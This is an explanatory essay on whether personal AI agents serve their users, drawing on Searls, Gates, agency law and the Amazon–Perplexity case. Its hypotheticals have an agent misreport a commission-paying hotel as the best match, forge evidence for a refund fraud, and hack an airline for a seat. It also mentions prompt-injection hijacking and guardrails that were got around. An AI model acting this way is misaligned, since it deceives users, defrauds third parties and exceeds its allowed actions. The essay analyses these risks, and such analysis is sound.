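# Doc Searls, Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman on AI agents that work for the individual

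## What it means for an AI agent to work for its user

A personal agent is AI software that knows a person's affairs and acts for that person, for example by buying, booking or negotiating, whereas a chatbot produces text for someone to act on. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) describes the usual construction as a language model surrounded by software that lets it split a goal into steps, store information between steps, and operate websites and other programs. Asked to arrange an overseas holiday, such an agent would compare destinations, check them against the person's budget, and book the flights and rooms.

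Several parties have a stake in what the agent does. The user gives the instructions. One company trains the model, and the same company or another runs the agent built on it. When the agent makes a purchase, there is also a seller, who often sells through a platform. A platform is a company whose service stands between users and others and sets the terms for both, such as a large shop, search engine or social network. Third parties take no part in the deal but can be made worse off by it. Loyalty here means that the agent puts its user's interests ahead of those of its maker, advertisers or sellers. Misuse means using an AI system with intent to harm or defraud others.

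Doc Searls, Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman have argued, in different ways, that AI should strengthen the individual user. Searls, an American journalist and co-author of *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, founded a project at Harvard on tools that customers use to manage companies. He now promotes personal AI, which people own and operate themselves, and MyTerms, a standard for the privacy terms their agents offer. His ties are mostly to nonprofits, including Customer Commons, which he co-founded.

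Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, forecast in a November 2023 essay that everyone online would have an agent. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but continued to advise the company, which sells its own agents and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and invests in start-ups through the venture firm Greylock. He wrote *Superagency* (2025) with Greg Beato, which treats wide access to AI as a source of safety. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, sat on OpenAI's until 2023, and co-founded Inflection AI, which made the personal chatbot Pi.

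### One hotel booking, two faults

Suppose a user asks an agent for a quiet room near a conference for under 150 euros a night. Hotel A meets the request and costs 130 euros. Hotel B costs 148, is on a noisy street, and pays the agent's maker a commission. If the agent books Hotel B and reports it as the best match, it is disloyal to the user, who pays more for a worse room. The user is unlikely to notice, having delegated the job to avoid comparing forty hotels.

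Suppose the maker takes no commissions and the agent books Hotel A. After a good stay, the user wants the money back. The agent generates photographs of mould in the bathroom, writes a convincing complaint, and disputes the card payment when the hotel declines to refund it. Every step serves the user's interests as the user sees them, but this is misuse. The hotel pays for it, and so do later guests if the hotel raises its prices.

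The obvious remedies for the first fault are to ban commissions, make the company disclose them, let outsiders audit the rankings, or hand the system to the user. All of them bring what the agent does closer to what the user wants. In the mould fraud the agent already does what the user wants, so none of them helps. If anything, the fraud gets easier, because the agent now knows more about its user's affairs and no company is watching. Likewise, a filter that blocks fake complaints does not remove the commission.

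The two cures also conflict. An agent can refuse the fraud only if someone other than the user has set a limit that the user cannot lift. A company that can set such limits can use them to stop forged photographs, but also to keep Hotel A out of the results. Anyone proposing agents that serve the individual has to decide who sets those limits.

Two other dangers resemble misuse but need different remedies. One is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a hotel's web page for visiting agents to forward the guest's card details. The user is the victim, and the remedy is better security.

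The other danger is an agent that breaks rules for a user who meant no harm. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier gave a hypothetical case in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, published on his blog Schneier on Security in the summer of 2026. Someone asks an agent to book a flight, the website shows the flight as sold out, and the agent hacks the airline to get the seat. Schneier argues that people leave most of the limits on a request unspoken, and a capable agent will find actions they forgot to rule out. Asking the user before doing anything drastic would greatly reduce this danger, because an honest user will say no, but it wouldn't prevent misuse, because a fraudster would approve.

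### What the law asks of human agents

People have delegated business to brokers, lawyers and travel agents for centuries, and the common law of agency governs the relationship. Kolt works from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty to the client, known in law as the principal. The agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or exploit the principal's confidential information. A human travel agent who secretly took Hotel B's commission would breach the rule against profiting from the principal's transactions.

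The duty to obey is narrower, because it covers only lawful instructions. A travel agent whose client asks for forged photographs of mould can refuse without wronging the client, and an agent who complies is personally liable for the fraud. The law thus requires agents to be loyal within limits, and it can punish them for being disloyal or for exceeding those limits.

With AI agents the arrangement comes apart. Under the Restatement a computer program cannot at present be an agent at all; it is an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt therefore borrows the law's concepts and does not claim that its duties already bind software. Even as a model for new rules, though, agency law relies on tools that Kolt expects to work badly:

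- *Incentives.* A commission or a bonus can tie a human agent's interests to the principal's. An AI agent has no pay to lose, and a program built to care about its own money would acquire the very conflict of interest that the law exists to prevent. Many failures also come from lack of competence, which no reward repairs.
- *Monitoring.* Agents may act too fast, too often and too strangely for people to follow. Other AI systems could do the watching, but they can fail in the same ways.
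- *Penalties.* Fines, prison and disgrace deter people. Nobody has shown how they would deter software.

Kolt also doubts that today's agents are loyal. For-profit companies build them, and even an agent with no self-interest could use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. One company might supply both the buyer's agent and the seller's in the same negotiation.

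Kolt himself proposes that agents serve a wider set of interests than the user's, because an agent devoted to a single person's goals "might embolden malicious actors" and can harm others even when nobody intends it. The risk of malicious actors supports this conclusion less than he suggests. Human agency law already deals with malicious clients by limiting the agent's duty of obedience to lawful instructions, and it keeps the agent loyal to one principal in everything else. The stronger case for wider interests is conduct that is lawful or nearly so but still hurts outsiders, such as Kolt's examples of unfair price discrimination and purchases that do great environmental damage. A rule against unlawful acts gives little guidance in such cases, so somebody has to decide whose interests count, a question Kolt leaves open.

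### Who can refuse a harmful request

The mould fraud has to get past four points at which somebody could stop it.

The first is the model, which its maker can train to decline requests for false evidence, though the training is imperfect. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with guardrails against use in cyberattacks, and people got around them within days, according to Schneier on Security. Schneier concludes that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. A model's response also depends only on the input it receives, and a request for a realistic picture of mould on bathroom tiles could come from a fraudster or from someone training building inspectors.

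The agent software, which Schneier calls the "harness", is mostly ordinary code that connects the user to one or more models, determines what they may do, and supplies tools such as web search. It handles the booking, the pictures and the complaint in sequence, so its operator is more likely than the model's maker to recognise the fraud. The operator can withhold tools, demand proof, or keep a log. But all of this depends on who the operator is, because a user who runs the software at home can delete the checks. Good harnesses are not scarce either. Schneier describes how open-source programmers built ones that steered other models towards the hacking abilities of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

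The next obstacle is the hotel, which can inspect the room before the guest leaves, hold a deposit, or refuse to deal with agents. A platform can also close the guest's account. These defences work no matter whose agent the guest uses or what its owner has removed from it, so they are the most dependable of the four if people come to own their agents. But they also burden honest guests, and a platform can just as easily use them against competitors.

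The law comes last, after the damage is done, and an agent can file the same false complaint with a thousand hotels before the first case reaches a judge. Fraud is illegal whether a person commits it by hand or through software. A court can punish the user even if it cannot punish the program, but someone has to trace the complaint to its author. Kolt points to proposals for identifiers that reveal an agent's involvement and for records of what it did. He also warns of a problem of many hands, since the agent's designers, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it may each bear part of the responsibility.

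### Amazon against Perplexity

Courts are already considering whether the other party can refuse to deal with a user's agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser named Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. A district judge found the question close but sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from the store. PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) dates that ruling to March 2026.

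The appeal depended on who accesses Amazon's computers. One of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that view and lifted the ban. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Because those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user accesses the store, with the assistant's help. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users themselves to criminal liability. They also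 wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In the latest ruling in the case, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court, like the Restatement, treats the agent as a tool in a person's hands. That favours users who want an agent to shop for them, but it also makes the user the natural person to blame when the agent cheats someone. The ruling covers only "access" under the two hacking statutes and leaves claims in contract and tort open. The lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor advise makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A company whose agent ran entirely on its own servers might well have lost.

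Amazon has since turned to contract arguments. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice telling shoppers that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use they agreed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. The demand for identification has merit, since a hotel or shop can hardly trace fraud to an agent that passes for a person. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, because a user may want an agent precisely to get past what the shop would like to show. Amazon also has its own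 shopping assistant to protect.

A dispute with Amazon doesn't make an agent loyal to its user, either. On 30 November, Perplexity faced a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

Some economists predicted this kind of conflict, because agents that click through web pages as a human would antagonise businesses that depend on advertising. They expect these agents to be replaced by ones that deal directly with sellers' own agents, and they ask who will control the market where the agents meet. In a closed market, a few large companies decide which agents may deal with each other, much as app stores decide which programs people can install on their phones. In an open market, any agent can trade with any other, as any browser can load any website.

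Open markets would weaken platforms, because a buyer's agent could find and bargain with sellers by itself, and switching between middlemen would be easy. Closed markets would leave the profits with the gatekeepers and invite paid rankings, which are like Hotel B's commission on a larger scale. But a gatekeeper can screen out fraudulent sellers and insure buyers against an agent's mistakes, and it could expel the guest with the forged photographs. An open market has no gatekeeper, so buyers and sellers would need shared standards for finding one another, establishing trust and keeping their agents secure.

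## Doc Searls: agents that customers own

Doc Searls argued for an open market of this kind well before software could shop. In a March 2006 *Linux Journal* article, he called it the intention economy, a market that runs on what buyers say they want instead of on sellers' guesses about them. In his example, a traveller renting a car would announce the dates, destination and type of car to all the rental companies at once, turn down the usual extras in advance, and let the companies compete. His Harvard project, ProjectVRM, began the same year, and he expanded the argument into the book *The Intention Economy* (2012).

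VRM stands for vendor relationship management. The name deliberately reverses customer relationship management (CRM), the software companies use to keep customer records and plan what to sell people next. Someone who has stayed at forty hotels may appear in forty CRM systems, each with its own terms, but has no such system of their own. VRM tools would give customers one, where they could keep track of every seller and set privacy preferences for all of them in one place.

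Searls is also interested in what happens after a purchase. On the project's blog, ProjectVRM, he discusses the analyst Esteban Kolsky's remark that companies concentrate on the "buy cycle" while customers spend most of their time in the "own cycle", the long period of using and fixing what they bought. Nitin Badjatia, whose work Searls promotes on ProjectVRM, expects customers' agents to tell companies why the customer bought the product, whether it solved the problem, and which competitors the customer is now considering. A hotel could learn that its lift kept a guest awake and that the guest slept better at another hotel nearby.

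For most of these twenty years customers had no practical tool for any of this, but Searls now expects personal AI to provide one. People would own it as they own shoes or a bicycle, whereas an assistant that a company runs and adjusts to each user is only personalised. In a post quoted by the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes, Searls complained that OpenAI and Google blur the two by using the term "personal AI" for a service the customer does not control. Downes also thought the post was mostly an advertisement for Kwaai, a nonprofit that develops open-source personal AI. Searls is Kwaai's unpaid "Chief Intention Officer", so he is not a neutral judge of the idea.

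Such an AI would manage mundane, scattered data. Searls's list includes health records from more than twenty providers, bank and travel records, subscriptions, work history, and viewing data that his televisions collect but he cannot see. In 2025 he asked ChatGPT for a plan to organise it all, then invited his readers to correct the answer.

### A hotel booking on the guest's terms

The earlier hotel booking would go roughly as follows in the market that Searls describes.

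1. The guest's agent sends out an intentcast, an announcement to the whole market of what the guest wants to buy: a quiet room near the conference, two nights, under 150 euros. It reveals only what hotels need in order to make an offer, which does not include the guest's name.
2. The hotels' agents reply with offers, and the guest's agent compares them. Hotel B has nobody to pay a commission to, since the agent belongs to the guest.
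3. The guest's agent offers Hotel A a set of privacy terms under MyTerms, the nickname of the standard IEEE 7012. The terms come from a short list that a neutral nonprofit publishes, initially Customer Commons. The most basic agreement, SD-BASE, restricts the hotel to delivering the service and forbids it to share the guest's data with third parties.
4. The hotel's software accepts, declines, or accepts an alternative that the guest has named from the same list. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and store identical records. If it declines, the guest can record the refusal and make it public.
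5. The agent books the room. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that a deal negotiated in this way can already bind the customer under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, just as if the customer had done the negotiating.

A month later, a tour company writes to an email address that the guest gave only to Hotel A. The guest's agent retrieves the signed terms. The hotel holds the same text, so neither side can dispute what they agreed to. One of Searls's main complaints about cookie notices is that people who click on them usually keep no record.

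The record proves what the hotel promised, but it doesn't prove that the hotel broke its promise. Here the guest has evidence of a leak only because the address was unique to the hotel. The record also wouldn't settle an argument about whether the room was quiet, because MyTerms covers privacy and the description of the room is part of the contract of sale. The intentcast has a weakness too. If a guest announces a limit of 150 euros, Hotel A learns that it can try charging 149 instead of the 130 it would have charged. Only competition from other hotels holds the price down, so intentcasting should work better for booking a hotel room in a large city than for hiring the only plumber in a village.

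### Will companies accept?

Searls argues that companies that sign could drop their cookie notices, reduce their legal risk, lose fewer customers, and learn directly from customers what they now guess from surveillance. He compares the list of agreements to Creative Commons, the licences with which authors permit others to reuse their work. But an author can apply a Creative Commons licence alone, whereas a MyTerms agreement takes effect only if a company accepts it. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow their visitors, failed largely because most websites ignored it. MyTerms improves on Do Not Track by adding a signed contract and a record of refusals, but companies can still ignore it.

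How much a company would give up by signing SD-BASE depends on how it earns its money. Searls writes on ProjectVRM that a typical website gets paid for letting third parties harvest its visitors' data. Hotel A earns its money from rooms and would give up little, but a news site that depends on targeted advertising would lose a good part of its income. Searls hopes that micropayments or new kinds of subscription will replace that income, but they have not yet done so.

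He also says that no regulation will ever make companies respect privacy, citing European cookie rules, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. This goes too far, because a contract's value depends on what a court will award for breaking it, and hardly any guest will sue over a leaked email address. A regulator can act for thousands of guests at once. Identical signed records would make a regulator's job much easier, which seems a better argument for MyTerms than the claim that it can replace regulation.

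The IEEE, the engineering association that also maintains the Wi-Fi standard, began the work in 2017 with Searls as chair of the working group. Publication was due in January 2026, with a launch event in London on the 28th. By then there were five draft agreements, SD-BASE and four others covering data portability, intentcasting, data for good causes, and AI training. On 18 April, nearly three months after the launch, Searls (2026) announced that the standard was finished and available to download, and appealed for somebody to write the plugins that websites and browsers need to use it. A few projects were under way, but an ordinary hotel that wanted to accept one of these agreements still lacked the basic tool to do so.

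### The market of 2022

Searls has made one forecast precise enough to check. As he recounts on ProjectVRM (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* put his essay "The Customer as a God" on the cover of its Marketplace section on 23 July 2012. The essay opens on a Saturday morning in 2022, when shoppers can safely and anonymously tell the whole market what they are looking for. In 2025 Searls wrote that this future had not arrived and that customers remained "digital serfs" of Amazon, Apple, Google and the other large platforms.

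In his January essay *AI Is the World's Largest Magic 8 Ball*, Searls (2026) wrote, "In retrospect, I was wrong." He is still sure that the prediction will come true, but does not expect either personal AI or the intention economy to prove itself in his lifetime. He appeals to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. He may be right, but a forecast with no date cannot be proved wrong, so it is more useful to ask what delayed the intention economy.

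One obstacle was technical, because in 2012 a hotel's computer could not interpret a request in ordinary language, and there were no forms that every seller would recognise. Language models have largely removed this obstacle. On ProjectVRM, Searls endorses the commentator Simon Taylor's argument that an agent with a clear order, a budget and a list of constraints leaves advertisers with nothing to guess at and no attention to capture.

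The other obstacle is commercial, and AI has not removed it. A platform that profits from captive customers has little reason to answer a request addressed to the whole market, and Amazon's efforts to keep outside agents out of its store suggest that the big platforms know this. Taylor's argument about advertising is also too hasty. Sellers who can no longer persuade the shopper can try to influence the agent instead, for example by writing product descriptions to sway a language model. And many shoppers do not know what they want until they see it.

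In 2025 Searls expected Visa Intelligent Commerce, a programme that lets AI agents pay with their users' cards, to bring about intentcasting on a large scale. It might, but Visa works with the large AI companies, and the programme doesn't require buyers to own their agents. Customers could end up announcing what they intend to buy through software that belongs to someone else.

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warn that this could lead to a market in which companies infer people's intentions from their conversations with AI, steer them, and sell them to whoever will pay. They call this the intention economy, which is Searls's phrase for something close to the opposite. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are dreading a noisy conference week. In Searls's market, hotels would respond only after the person decided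 to look for a room and said so. Chaudhary and Penn fear that hotels would already be bidding for the right to suggest one, and that the chatbot's maker could nudge the person towards the winner, perhaps without them ever realising it.

Searls's remedy for this danger is for customers to own their agents. As he puts it on ProjectVRM, the agent works in its owner's "own castle", so there is no reason for it to pass on what it is told. This works well against an assistant's maker that draws inferences about the customer. It protects less well against sellers, because every hotel that receives an intentcast learns that somebody will be in town on those dates, even if it does not get the booking. One of the five draft agreements covers intentcasting, and its value will depend on whether losing bidders have to accept it before they see the request.

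### Which part the customer owns

An agent's memory, the software that runs the agent, and the model that does its reasoning can each have a different owner. Searls insists that people own their agents but accepts that they may "rent or borrow" models from large companies. Peter Kaminski, whom Searls calls his go-to person on personal AI, works this way. Since the spring of 2026, Kaminski has used a small team of long-lasting agents with names, memories and limited autonomy. They keep their memories and working files on a machine on his premises, while their reasoning runs in the cloud.

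This protects the archive better than the text such an agent is working with, because the agent has to send that text to the company that runs the model. A question about a medical diagnosis reveals much more than a hotel booking does.

The maker of a rented model could also put its own interests ahead of the guest's. If the model ranks the hotels, a maker with an interest in Hotel B could tilt the ranking toward it, even though the guest owns the agent and all its files. The guest is still better off than with a company's assistant, because the agent's owner can switch models or ask two of them the same question and compare the answers.

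A rented model helps against misuse, because its maker may have trained it to refuse the mould photographs. But Searls also writes that agents that make MyTerms agreements must be "private instruments of full sovereignty", free from surveillance or control by any outside actor. A refusal trained in by the model's maker is such control. Taken literally, the principle rules out rented models that refuse things, so if Searls accepts those models, his agents are less sovereign than he says.

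A person can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machine. Then no company sees the questions or biases the ranking, but no company can refuse to help with the forgery either. Although the maker may have trained the model to decline such requests, a determined user can undo that training. The hotel and the courts then have to deal with the fraud.

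Full ownership also makes the owner responsible for security, and the agent OpenClaw was an early example of the risks. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it, under another name, in late 2025. Users run it on their own computers, connect it to a model of their choice, and give it orders through messaging apps. In early 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw: if a user clicked a single malicious link, an attacker could take control of the agent and run commands on the user's computer. Around the same time the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 were malicious. Many of these tricked users into installing software that steals passwords.

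These were hijackings, and a model maker's refusals offered little protection because the attackers targeted the computer and the passwords on it. One young and very popular project does not prove that self-run agents must be insecure. Company-run agents can be hijacked too, and a break-in at a large provider could expose millions of people at once. But a company can employ security staff and fix its service for everyone overnight. The owner of a personal agent has to notice the problem, install the update and judge whether an add-on is safe. Searls rates his technical skills as modest, and most of the people he wants to equip know less than he does.

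### Users who mean harm

When Searls writes about abuse on ProjectVRM, he usually means companies that track people. But according to his summary of the MyTerms standard, the basic agreement also places one duty on the individual, which is to respect the establishment and its services. That could be developed into a rule against the mould fraud, but "respect" is vague, and a guest willing to forge photographs will readily sign the agreement.

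Searls came closer to the problem in two 2026 posts. The first, "Personal Agentry", responds to technology investor Esther Dyson's proposal for a registry of AI agents, similar to the one for internet domain names. In the excerpt that oook.info's *May 2026 AI links* (2026) reproduces, Searls supports the registry's aim of holding agents and their operators accountable. He points out that it seems designed for the agents of companies such as Google and OpenAI, and asks that it also respect agents that belong entirely to individuals.

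The second is a long post that oook.info's *June 2026 AI links* (2026) lists on 20 June as "The George Carlin Model of AI". The title refers to the comedian's routine about people needing a place for their stuff. Searls argues that big companies' AI is full of everyone else's stuff. In *AI Links, 6/26/2026*, the economist Arnold Kling (2026) quotes Searls's point that a personal agent enters into relationships when it books a hotel, moves money or shares health data, and that these relationships require "identity, delegated authority, obligations, records, audit trails, and remedies."

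These requirements would help somewhat against the mould fraud. Identification would let the hotel know whom to pursue. Proof of delegated authority would prevent the guest from claiming that the agent acted on its own, and an audit trail might show when the agent made the pictures. The trail is the weak point because it is stored on the guest's computer, where the guest can edit it. A record is hard to falsify only if both sides hold it, and the guest would not ask the hotel to countersign a forgery. The hotel would do better to have both agents sign a dated set of photographs at check-out.

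Identifying guests also conflicts with the anonymity that Searls promises shoppers, unless guests stay anonymous while looking and identify themselves when they book, or a third party holds their names and discloses them only under a court order. Searls supports work on digital credentials that prove a single fact, such as holding a driving licence, without revealing the rest. These would suit the first arrangement well. The second brings back an intermediary with power over the user, though much less power than Amazon has.

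All of this assumes that the parties have made a deal. Suppose somebody uses a personal agent to imitate a stranger's voice and ask the stranger's parents for money, or to flood a former partner with threats from invented senders. The victims have signed nothing, hold no record, and never dealt with an agent that identified itself. A registry helps them only if unregistered agents cannot reach them. Telephone and email companies would have to block those agents, which would bring back gatekeepers.

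Monitoring is the other obvious way to protect outsiders. In the same post in which he quotes Searls, Kling discusses the columnist Holman Jenkins's prediction that AI will inevitably watch how people use AI, in order to stop harmful projects before they succeed. Kling agrees that surveillance is coming and wants a separate institution to audit whoever carries it out. Searls could hardly accept such surveillance, since an agent under observation is no longer private in his sense. But his requirements work only after harm has occurred and only between parties who have dealt with each other, so he would need another way to protect the parents in the voice fraud.

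*Rise of the KnowMeBots (2025)*, a paper from a Colorado technology law journal, separates the two concerns into two agendas. The "AI Accountability" agenda calls for transparency and oversight at the institutions that provide AI, and for guardrails on the riskiest uses. The "AI Agency" agenda would give ordinary people trusted personal agents they can use to pursue their own interests, for instance by questioning and contesting decisions that an institution's AI has made about them. The paper argues that the first agenda is important but incomplete without the second.

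That is a fair description of what a person needs when a bank's software has refused them a loan. The bank should have to explain its decision, and the applicant should have an agent that can read the explanation and object. The division is less helpful once the applicant's agent can forge payslips. Neither agenda would prevent that if the applicant runs the whole system at home, so the bank would have to check the payslips with the employer.

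## Bill Gates: from forecasting personal agents to warning about AI

In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, published on 9 November 2023, Bill Gates predicted that within five years people would no longer pick an app for each task. They would tell their device in everyday language what they wanted, and it would draw on as much knowledge of their lives as they had chosen to give it. Anyone online would be able to have such an assistant. Gates hardly mentioned ownership, which Searls insists on.

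Gates defines an agent as software that responds to natural language and can accomplish many different tasks using information about its user. He contrasts it with Clippy, the animated paper clip that Microsoft put into Office and later dropped. He calls Clippy a bot, meaning software that is limited to one program, mostly waits until someone calls on it, and retains nothing from one session to the next. An agent works across programs, learns its user's habits and makes suggestions unprompted, although the user "will always make the final decisions". For a trip, a bot can find hotels within a budget, while an agent can also suggest a destination based on whether its user likes to return to the same places.

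Gates was most excited about agents providing services that few people can afford. A health agent could help patients decide whether they need treatment, which would matter most in poor countries, where many people never see a doctor. A mental health agent could learn its user's life history, follow their heart rate through a watch, and suggest when to see a human therapist. A tutoring agent could use Minecraft to teach a child about volume and area. At work, an agent would draft business plans and sit in on meetings. For someone buying a camera, it would read reviews, recommend a model, and place the order once the user had decided.

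Gates expected agents to upend the software industry by replacing search sites, word processors, spreadsheets and many online shops. Search advertising, social networking, shopping and office software would merge into a single business.

Gates acknowledged several unsolved problems. Nobody knew how to store a person's interests and relationships so that an agent could recall them quickly and keep them private. Agents had no standard way to communicate with each other, and it was unclear whether a person's therapist agent and maths tutor agent should share information. The technology also cost too much and produced false information.

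### Whether competition would keep agents loyal

Gates wrote only a few sentences about whose interests agents would serve. He did not think any single company would dominate, and he expected fierce competition to make agents very cheap. Some would be free and carry advertising, but he thought people would pay for most of them, giving companies "an incentive to make agents work on your behalf and not an advertiser's".

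Gates is making a forecast about revenue, and he treats loyalty as a welcome by-product. He proposes no duty of loyalty and no ban on commissions. He asks who owns the data people share with their agents but doesn't pursue the question. He argues at length that agents will be useful, but only briefly that they will be loyal.

The argument is weak even as a forecast. A company can charge the guest a subscription and still take Hotel B's commission, and it won't lose customers to competitors over this if guests never find out. People who could not afford a human therapist are the most likely to settle for a free agent with advertising, and they may tell it their most sensitive secrets. Gates saw this danger and remarked that nobody wants advertisements based on what they told their therapist agent. An agent that has learned about someone for years is also hard to leave unless they can take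 its memory with them, which weakens the competition Gates relies on.

Gates has sounded less sure of that competition elsewhere. In remarks reported by Goldman Sachs, he spoke of a winner who would take today's scattered, high-profit businesses and "move them into a single area". He put the odds that the winner would be a start-up rather than an established company at 50/50, and said he would be disappointed if Microsoft were not a contender. A company that ran such a merged business would earn money from advertisers and shops as well as from users, so it would have to serve all three.

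Karpf's blog post *On AI agents* asks how digital butlers are supposed to get paid, and he expects the need to make money to keep agents from serving their users. He points out that Amazon's algorithm is a sales assistant, because it exists to sell as many products as possible. He thinks companies could have built real digital butlers decades ago but saw little money in it. That underrates the technical problem, since before language models no software could reliably handle an ordinary request. His point about money still holds, though, and Gates's only reply is that users will pay.

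### The forecast after three years

The five years run until November 2028, but much of the technology has arrived early. Comet shops for its user, people give OpenClaw orders through messaging apps, and Kaminski's agents store information long-term. In 2025 Google published a protocol for communication between agents, so that gap has at least begun to close. Gates guessed that earbuds would be the first big breakthrough in how people interact with agents, but it came through browsers and messaging apps instead.

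Gates was less accurate about how agents would affect shopping. He expected them to find the best price without being tied to a few vendors, but did not consider that a vendor might block them, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's and Meta's. Agents also have not replaced shops' websites, because Perplexity's Comet clicks through the same pages a person would.

Agents are also some way from having a "rich understanding of your life", and better models alone will not give it to them. Companies hold much of the information an agent would need, such as Searls's scattered health and viewing records, and the agent can know only what they release. Gates has nevertheless repeated his prediction that everyone will have an agent, this time to help people decide what deserves their attention, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates predicts "we will all have an AI agent"*.

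### Two questions without answers

In his November 2023 essay, Gates addresses misuse in one bracketed sentence at the end of his discussion of technical problems. He worries less about rogue agents than about "human criminals using agents for malign purposes". A little later he asks when an agent will refuse to do something that could harm its user or someone else, and who chooses the values built into agents.

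He answers neither question. He mentions a forum on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised, where participants discussed the need for strong legislation, but he does not say what the legislation should require.

Gates's question about refusals conflicts with his promise that users will always make the final decisions. The guest who wants forged photographs of mould has made a final decision, and an agent that refuses overrules it. The question also covers both harm to the user and harm to others, which need different answers. To protect the hotel, an agent can follow the rule for human agents, who only have to obey lawful instructions. That rule doesn't help when a healthy adult wants to book a dangerous but legal climbing trip. Some users would want the agent to object, and others would call that disloyal.

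Gates had written more about misuse four months earlier, in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023). His main argument is that people responded to the first car crashes with speed limits and safety standards, and can manage AI in a similar way. He also expects AI to help with many of the problems it causes.

One of Gates's examples resembles the voice fraud that Searls's system could not stop. A parent gets a message in their child's voice, saying that the child has been kidnapped and that $1,000 must arrive within ten minutes. Gates hopes that people will learn to doubt such messages, as most learned to doubt emails from Nigerian princes, and that software will detect the fakes. He admits that forgers will find ways around each detector. With only ten minutes to act, a parent would probably do better to call the child than to rely on a detector.

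The case for using AI against AI is much stronger in computer security. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software, which used to take long, tedious trial and error, and AI speeds up the search for both. Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it. Gates therefore wanted security teams to have the latest tools, and he opposed temporarily halting new AI developments because criminals would not stop. He also suggested a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

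Gates argues against a halt on the assumption that criminals can keep improving their tools by themselves. But few gangs can train a leading model, so a halt on the big developers would have slowed the criminals too. AI is also most useful for defense where there is something to patch. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best.

### How strong is the biological warning?

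By January 2026, biological threats had become Gates's main concern. In his annual letter, which Pringle (2026) reproduces in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, he names the use of AI by bad actors and the disruption of the job market as the two big challenges of the next decade. He recalls his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic. He now considers a natural pandemic less of a danger than terrorists, or another non-government group, using open-source AI to design a biological weapon.

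Gates gives no probabilities, so this ranking is a personal judgement. His reason for singling out open models is clearer, since anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and use it without any company monitoring them.

Hong and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the help of mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone on practical tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

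Fewer than a dozen people completed the core set, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested beginners doing practical work, whereas Gates wrote about designing a weapon, and a terrorist group might recruit a trained biologist. The trial is still relevant to his letter because open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so the open tools available in January 2026 were probably not much better than the models the novices used. If Gates had untrained people in mind, the evidence did not yet support his warning.

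Developers are more worried about newer models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes how general models, which make specialised biological software easier to use, could combine with automated laboratories, which give non-experts access to sophisticated procedures. That combination could remove the practical difficulty that defeated most of the novices.

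In September Gates went further, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed both a cyber and a biological danger threshold early in the year, according to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026). He said that only states used to be able to design a new pathogen, but now small groups can do it with the latest AI tools.

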